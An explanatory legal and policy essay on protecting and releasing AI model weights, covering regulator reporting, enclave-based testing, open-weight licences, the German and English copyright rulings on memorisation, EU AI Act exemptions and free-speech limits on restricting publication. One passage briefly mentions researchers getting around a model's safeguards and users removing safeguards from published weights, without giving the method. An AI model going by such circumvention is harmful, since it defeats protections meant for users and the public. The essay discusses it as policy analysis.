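The EU code gives the regulator more information than the public. A company must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must set out the company's Security Goal, its defences and any departures from the listed measures. Only national security laws can justify redactions. A company acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The report allows the AI Office to question a weak security plan before a theft, which an official who sees only a redacted framework cannot easily do.

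Sharing a trade secret with a regulator does not normally end its protection, as long as the regulator keeps it confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to respect trade secrets, request only the information they strictly need and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Public records laws in California and New York do not apply to incident reports or to companies' assessments of risks from internal use. When passing reports to other agencies, California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while New York's office may consider them but does not have to.

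US developers may also have a constitutional claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that a pesticide maker had submitted to a federal agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. If the government promises to keep a secret confidential and then discloses it, it may have to pay compensation. Compensation would be a poor remedy if officials disclosed details that helped someone steal a model, so regulators should collect no more information than they can protect. Regulators rarely need the weights themselves to judge how well a company guards them.

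Outside testers are a harder case because they have to use the model. The code generally requires companies to have independent evaluators assess it. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists two exceptions, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must include any available reports from evaluators and outside security reviewers in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality agreements. The testers decide whether to publish their findings.

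Most tests don't require a copy of the weights. An evaluator can send questions through a programming interface and record the answers, as a customer does. A developer can provide a version with fewer safeguards through the same interface. The Commission can demand access to a model for its own evaluation and fine a provider that refuses.

Some research requires deeper access to a model, for example to measure activity inside the network or to fine-tune the model and see whether dangerous abilities emerge. Under the draft SL5 standard, this work would have to take place inside an enclave, where only tested and digitally signed code may run. An outside researcher would need the developer's permission to run each program, and intensive vetting or an escort to enter the building. A developer could use such rules to keep critics out, even if it adopted them for good reasons.

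As a compromise, the tester could write the program and the developer could run it inside the enclave, returning only the results. The tester would then have to trust that the developer ran it on the right model. A cryptographic hash could reduce this problem. The developer would give the regulator the hash of the weights file before the test, and an inspector could later calculate the hash of the file in use on the developer's computers. If the two matched, the regulator would know that the files were the same without holding a copy of the weights.

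## How legal protection shapes open-weight release

If a developer published a model's weights, outside testers would need no enclave or escort, because anyone could download, inspect and retrain the model. But the developer would permanently give up most of the legal control it has over a closed-weight model.

### What publication changes

Trade secret protection is the only intellectual property right that reliably covers model weights in the United States, and publishing the weights ends it. The developer loses protection only for what it publishes. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not the training data, so it can still claim the data and its undisclosed training methods as trade secrets.

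Copyright and the EU database right would both survive publication, but weights probably qualify for neither, so a developer that wants to keep some control after release has to rely on a licence. Publishing the weights also generally frees the developer from US export rules on them.

### Conditions and promises

An open-weight licence can work both as a copyright licence and as a contract. As a copyright licence, it permits acts that would otherwise infringe, such as copying the file. If that permission depends on a condition, a user who copies the file while breaking the condition infringes copyright. As a contract, it contains promises, and a user who breaks one is liable to the developer under contract law.

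*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) shows why it matters whether someone who releases a free product can sue for copyright infringement or only for breach of contract. Robert Jacobsen published software for controlling model railways under a licence that required anyone who redistributed it to credit the authors and describe any changes. A competitor took some of the files and did neither. The Federal Circuit treated these terms as conditions of the licence, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement and ask for an injunction. A contract claim would have been worth little, because he charged nothing and had lost no sales.

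A developer cannot turn every license term into a condition just by calling it one. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), players of World of Warcraft had agreed not to use bots that played the game for them. The Ninth Circuit held that a player who used a bot broke a promise but did not infringe copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying or any other exclusive right under copyright. By that reasoning, a duty to pass on a notice with each copy of the weights could be a condition, but a ban on training a competitor with the model's outputs would probably be only a promise, even if copyright protected the weights.

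If model weights have no copyright protection, no term in their licence can be a copyright condition. Henderson and Lemley conclude that traditional open-source licences then become "relatively meaningless", including copyleft licences, which require users to release their own versions on the same terms. The developer can still try to enforce the terms as a contract, but only against people who agreed to them.

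### Getting the file from someone else

A company that fills in a form and clicks "accept" before downloading weights has plainly agreed to the licence. But many users get the weights from a mirror site or a colleague, or download a modified version that a stranger has uploaded.

Developers try to bind these users by writing that anyone who uses the model accepts the terms. US courts generally require reasonable notice and some act that shows agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to bind a customer to terms linked at the bottom of each web page. A company that finds a licence file beside the weights, reads it and builds a product would find it harder to deny that it agreed. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a California court let a contract claim proceed against a company that had used free software and publicly said it held the software's public licence.

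Suppose company A accepts a licence, removes the licence file and gives the weights to company B. The developer can sue A if the licence required A to pass on the terms. B never agreed to the licence and may not know it exists. If the weights had copyright, B would infringe by copying them without permission, even if it didn't know about the licence. Without copyright, the developer has no obvious claim against B or against later recipients who haven't agreed to the licence either.

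### Three licences

Licences differ greatly in how much they require of users. The table compares Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 with two permissive licences, the MIT License and OpenMDW. The MIT License is a short software licence from the 1980s, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The Linux Foundation published OpenMDW in 2025 specifically for AI models.

| | Llama 4 Community License | MIT License | OpenMDW 1.0 |
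|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed, but companies with over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission | Allowed | Allowed |
| Limits on use | Acceptable-use policy; no rights in the multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | None | None |
| Training other models on the answers | Allowed, but a model that the user distributes must have "Llama" at the start of its name | No limits | Expressly no limits on outputs |
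| Passing on the weights | Include the licence and a notice, and display "Built with Llama" | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Keep the licence and any notices of origin |
| When the permission ends | Meta can end it for a breach; it also ends if the user brings certain intellectual property suits | No termination clause | If the user starts certain infringement suits over the materials |

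The two permissive licences lose little if weights have no copyright, because they require little more than a notice. The MIT License grants rights in "software" and its documentation, and it is unclear whether a file of weights is either. OpenMDW avoids this problem by granting permission under any copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in the materials, so the user does not have to work out which of those rights exist.

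Meta has more to lose if the law doesn't protect weights, because its license restricts who can use its models and how. The 700-million-user threshold keeps a few very large rivals from using the model freely, and the acceptable-use policy bans harmful uses. Meta can most easily enforce these terms against companies that accepted them on its own site.

### The licence breach resolved

In the fourth test case, a developer publishes weights under a licence that forbids using the model's outputs to train a competing model. A company lawfully downloads the weights, then uses the outputs to train a competing model anyway.

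The developer cannot rely on trade secret law, because the weights are public, or on computer-intrusion law, because the company had permission to download them. Even if a court recognised copyright in the weights, *MDY* suggests that the company broke a contractual promise and did not infringe the copyright. The developer is left with a contract claim, which must still overcome copyright pre-emption and any objection under competition law.

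If the claim succeeds, the developer has to prove its loss. A developer that normally sells exemptions from the ban for $2 million could claim that price. One that never sells them would have to show how much business it lost to the new model rather than to other models on the market. The developer could also terminate the licence, but by then the company has finished training and no longer needs the original weights. A court might order the company to stop further training. An order to delete the new model would be a much bigger step, because the developer owns nothing in it.

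The choice of licence can determine whether the developer has a claim. Under Llama 4's terms, the training would be lawful, and the company would be in breach only if it released its model without "Llama" in the name. Under the MIT License or OpenMDW, the developer would have no claim. A Chinese court might be more receptive to a developer with a restrictive licence, since one such court has already found that a company competed unfairly by ignoring the terms of an open speech dataset.

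### Do weak rights discourage release?

The usual argument for intellectual property is that people will not publish what others can freely copy. For model weights, the effect of legal protection on open release depends on how the developer expects to make money.

Suppose a developer can earn $100 million by keeping a model closed. If it publishes the weights, it expects to earn $50 million from hosting the model for customers who don't want to run it themselves. It also hopes to charge large companies $60 million in licence fees, for a total of $110 million, so publishing looks slightly better. But if weak legal rights make the licence so hard to enforce that only a third of those companies pay, the total falls to $70 million and the developer keeps the weights closed.

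Legal protection for weights would matter little to a developer that does not make its money by selling access to its models. A company that sells chips or advertising, for example, may gain from wide use of its model even if nobody pays for a licence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, where he explained that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in an interview the same year that the advantage from keeping technology closed is temporary, and that his company's real protection was its team.

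The release record fits the second case better. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. Both are permissive licences that give away nearly all control, so these developers cannot be relying on copyright to protect it. This evidence is one-sided, however, since nobody can count the models that developers kept closed because they lacked an enforceable licence.

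Weak rights are therefore most likely to discourage the middle option, in which a developer publishes weights but charges for commercial use or keeps competitors out. Trade secret law also discourages it, because it protects weights only while they are secret. A legislature could strengthen the middle option by creating a new right in published weights, but this would also give developers power over small companies and researchers who now use the models freely. Developers that already use permissive licences don't need the incentive.

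### Songs stored as parameters

Other people may have rights in what a model's weights contain, regardless of the developer's own rights in the weights. Two German rulings treat memorised songs as copies inside the model. The claimant in both was GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers.

In the first case, decided in November 2025, GEMA accused OpenAI of copying the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. A Munich court held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under German copyright law. OpenAI had relied on the exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them.

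PwC's *LG München* summarises why the court refused to extend that exception to copies in the model. The exception assumes that analysis extracts only information and leaves the authors' market unharmed, whereas a stored copy does lasting harm to that market. Authors also receive no payment under the exception. The court thought it wrong to make them bear the risk of memorisation when that risk came entirely from OpenAI. The judgment is under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

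The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers tested the model on six songs. For each, they entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "70s, Disco", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They submitted the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times for each of the other four. GEMA then gave the court the output that showed the copying most clearly.

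Suno's service makes two recordings for each prompt, so the 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would have produced 352. A single recording chosen from these is better evidence of what the model contains than of how often an ordinary user would get such a result. The lyrics restrict the rhythm somewhat but do not determine the notes, and a few hundred attempts would hardly ever produce the tune of a particular hit by chance. Suno had also trained on the songs. According to the blog post *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?*, the court accepted this inference but stressed that not every model memorises its training data.

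The court ordered Suno not to reproduce the six works in Germany "by storing parameters or other data structures" in the models behind versions 3.5 and 4 of its service. Each violation can cost Suno up to €250,000. Suno is based in the United States, but an outside provider hosted the model on servers in Germany to give German users faster responses. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), the court also banned the use of the songs for training in the United States, after finding that this was not fair use under American law. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls the judgment the first European ruling to impose liability for training that took place entirely outside the EU. The judgment is not final, but GEMA can enforce the bans provisionally if it provides security.

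### Getty Images v Stability AI

The leading English case had the opposite result. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It kept its claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an "infringing copy" that someone made elsewhere.

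In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge, Smith (2025), accepted Getty's argument that a digital file can be an infringing copy even if nobody ever puts it on a disc. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never did. In her view, they were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". An expert had pointed out that one of the training datasets took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much as the 3.44 gigabytes of weights. The weights were therefore far too small to store all the images.

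In a later ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree about what the statute means and no court had considered the point. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The court appears not to have decided the appeal by early December.

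### Where the rulings conflict

Much of the difference between the Getty and GEMA rulings comes from the evidence. Getty argued that using copies in training was enough to make Stable Diffusion an infringing copy, and did not claim that the model had memorised any of its photographs. GEMA claimed memorisation and offered outputs to prove it. The experts in the English case, Getty's, agreed that a network can learn general patterns with most of its weights and memorise individual images with others. An English court that saw proof of a memorised photograph could therefore follow Smith's reasoning and still find an infringing copy.

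The courts seem to disagree about how to describe learned parameters. Smith contrasted patterns with stored copies, while the Munich court held that parameters can be a copy if they let the model reproduce the work. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* supports the Munich court's view, since Franceschelli and colleagues argue that a model compresses different works with different degrees of loss. The size calculation in the English case shows that a model cannot store all of its training data, but it may still store some.

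Courts also disagree about whether training is fair use under American law. In 2025 two California judges found that training language models on books was fair use, although one of them refused to excuse a company's library of pirated copies. The Munich court reached the opposite result for Suno, which had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. American courts would not have to follow the Munich court's reading.

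A US ruling on whether an image model contains copies may take some time. In a suit by artists against Stability AI and others, the judge has moved the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). In the EU, Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini. That opinion does not bind the court, and holding Google liable for Gemini's answers would not settle whether the model's weights are a copy.

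### The publisher's risk

If weights contain copies, publishing them can be riskier than hosting the model. Smith reasoned that if Getty had been right, downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face, perhaps millions of them, would have counted as imports into the United Kingdom, and Stability would have been liable for distributing the model. It would not have been liable for its hosted service, DreamStudio, because the service ran on servers abroad and users never received the weights. Hosting abroad is less helpful in Germany, where the Suno judgment separately bans the company from making the songs available through its service.

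Publishing weights also makes memorisation easier to prove. GEMA had to submit 338 prompts and pick out the best results. With the weights, a rights holder can calculate the probability that the model gives to each word. Franceschelli and colleagues did this for Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", Llama 3 70B gave "green" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and it gave each of the remaining words more than 0.9. Together, these probabilities mean that the model would complete the sentence correctly at least 14% of the time, which would be unlikely if it had learned only grammar and meaning.

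After losing a case, the provider of a hosted model can remove the model from its servers and offer a retrained version. The publisher of an open-weight model can stop distributing it, but other people keep their copies. A company that stores a copy in Germany might then be sued itself. German law allows injunctions against infringers who are not at fault, although damages require at least negligence.

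Licences tend to leave users with the risk that a model infringes other people's rights. OpenMDW makes users responsible for clearing those rights, and Cooley warns that businesses running open weights themselves may lack the indemnity that many hosted services provide. A publisher's best protection is to prevent memorisation before release. The experts in the Getty case thought the main cause of memorisation was probably duplicates in the training data, so removing duplicates and testing the finished model for famous works should reduce the risk.

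### The EU AI Act's exemptions

The AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from documentation duties. Most providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. A provider outside the EU that meets these conditions also does not have to appoint a representative there.

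To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights under a qualifying licence. Guidelines issued by the European Commission in July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies above a certain number of users. Llama 4's licence therefore appears not to qualify, because it has a threshold of 700 million users. The MIT License and OpenMDW should qualify. The guidelines allow narrow safety restrictions, but the exemption does not apply if the provider charges for the model or requires users to provide personal data for access.

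Every provider of an open model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the training content. After the GEMA rulings, these two duties matter most, because they help rights holders find out whose works a model was trained on.

The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, which generally means those above the act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ and would lose the exemptions. Its provider would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model from the market, but that would not remove copies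 people have already downloaded, so the assessment is of little use unless it happens before release.

### Could the United States forbid publication?

The rule that keeps published weights outside US export controls is a regulation, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could try to narrow it. Reddie says open-weight models have been exempt in the past because nobody can contain their spread after publication. Requiring a licence before publication would avoid this problem, but it would raise a constitutional issue because American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official permission before they speak.

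The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as a controlled export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program and learned he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code is expression. It found the licensing system unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadlines and no real supervision by the courts. But the panel limited its ruling to source code, and the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, so the decision never became binding precedent.

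In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), law professor Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that the government may have good reasons to regulate what the code does. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting DeCSS, the DVD program from the *Bunner* case. It accepted that computer code is speech but found that the order was aimed at the program's function.

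Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, which people write and read to learn from one another. An optimiser produces weights, and nobody can read them the way they read code. The lack of a human author, which defeats copyright, would also weaken a developer's claim that weights are speech. The developer's best reply is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech even when the information was data on doctors' prescriptions. The developer could also point out that researchers publish weights so that others can study them and check their results.

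A court that followed *Junger* and *Corley* would probably accept that publishing weights has some protection and then ask whether the restriction went further than necessary. A narrow rule could survive, such as an act of Congress requiring a licence only for models that tests show can help a novice make a biological weapon, with a short deadline and a right of appeal. The government already restricts online files that let a machine make a gun. A private letter with no published criteria and no deadline, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, would be much closer to the system that the *Bernstein* panel rejected.

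A Chinese company that publishes weights in China has no First Amendment rights there, but Americans may have a right to receive what it publishes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

### The dispute over open release

The main argument for restricting open-weight release is that release disables the safeguards that closed developers depend on. When Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could train a new filter and apply it to every user. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, it could not have applied the filter to every user, and users could have removed the original safeguards.

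Henderson and Lemley report that people have already regularly modified open image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Most of these models' licences prohibit such use, but the San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, sued websites that misused open models. Henderson and Lemley see this as a reason for legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, so that enforcement does not depend on a developer's private terms. Such bans would work against a website whose owner can be found, but would do much less to stop a terrorist group that needs the model only once.

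Supporters of open release emphasise competition and outside scrutiny. Zuckerberg also argues in his letter that America's adversaries are good at espionage, so keeping models closed may deny them to small companies and universities while hostile governments obtain them anyway. This is a fair criticism of developers with poor security, but it depends on theft and publication having similar effects. A stolen model may stay with one government, whereas a published one also reaches people who could never have broken into a laboratory. Zuckerberg became more guarded in 2025, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

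Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure the danger by fine-tuning the model, as an attacker might, to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it only slightly exceeded what other open models could do. This test is a better basis for deciding whether to release a model than its size or training cost, because it measures what publication would add to abilities that people can already download. But the result depends on the testers' skill, and people could discover techniques after release that make the model more capable.

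US policy has mostly favoured open-weight release. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary review of new frontier models does not apply to open-weight ones. If so, the government has less chance to examine open-weight models, whose release cannot be reversed.

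Chinese models also raise concerns about dependence on foreign suppliers. Cooley notes that developers outside the United States, including in China, produce a substantial share of the top open-weight models, and that governments have begun considering these models' supply chains, data handling and security. Congress could, for example, keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and support American open models as an alternative.

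Measures like these would avoid most of the free-speech problem, because the government has wide freedom to choose what its own contractors use. A general ban on American open releases is also harder to justify if Chinese developers keep publishing strong models, because it would remove American alternatives while leaving the Chinese models available. The case for restricting a release is strongest when the model has a dangerous ability that no published model has yet.
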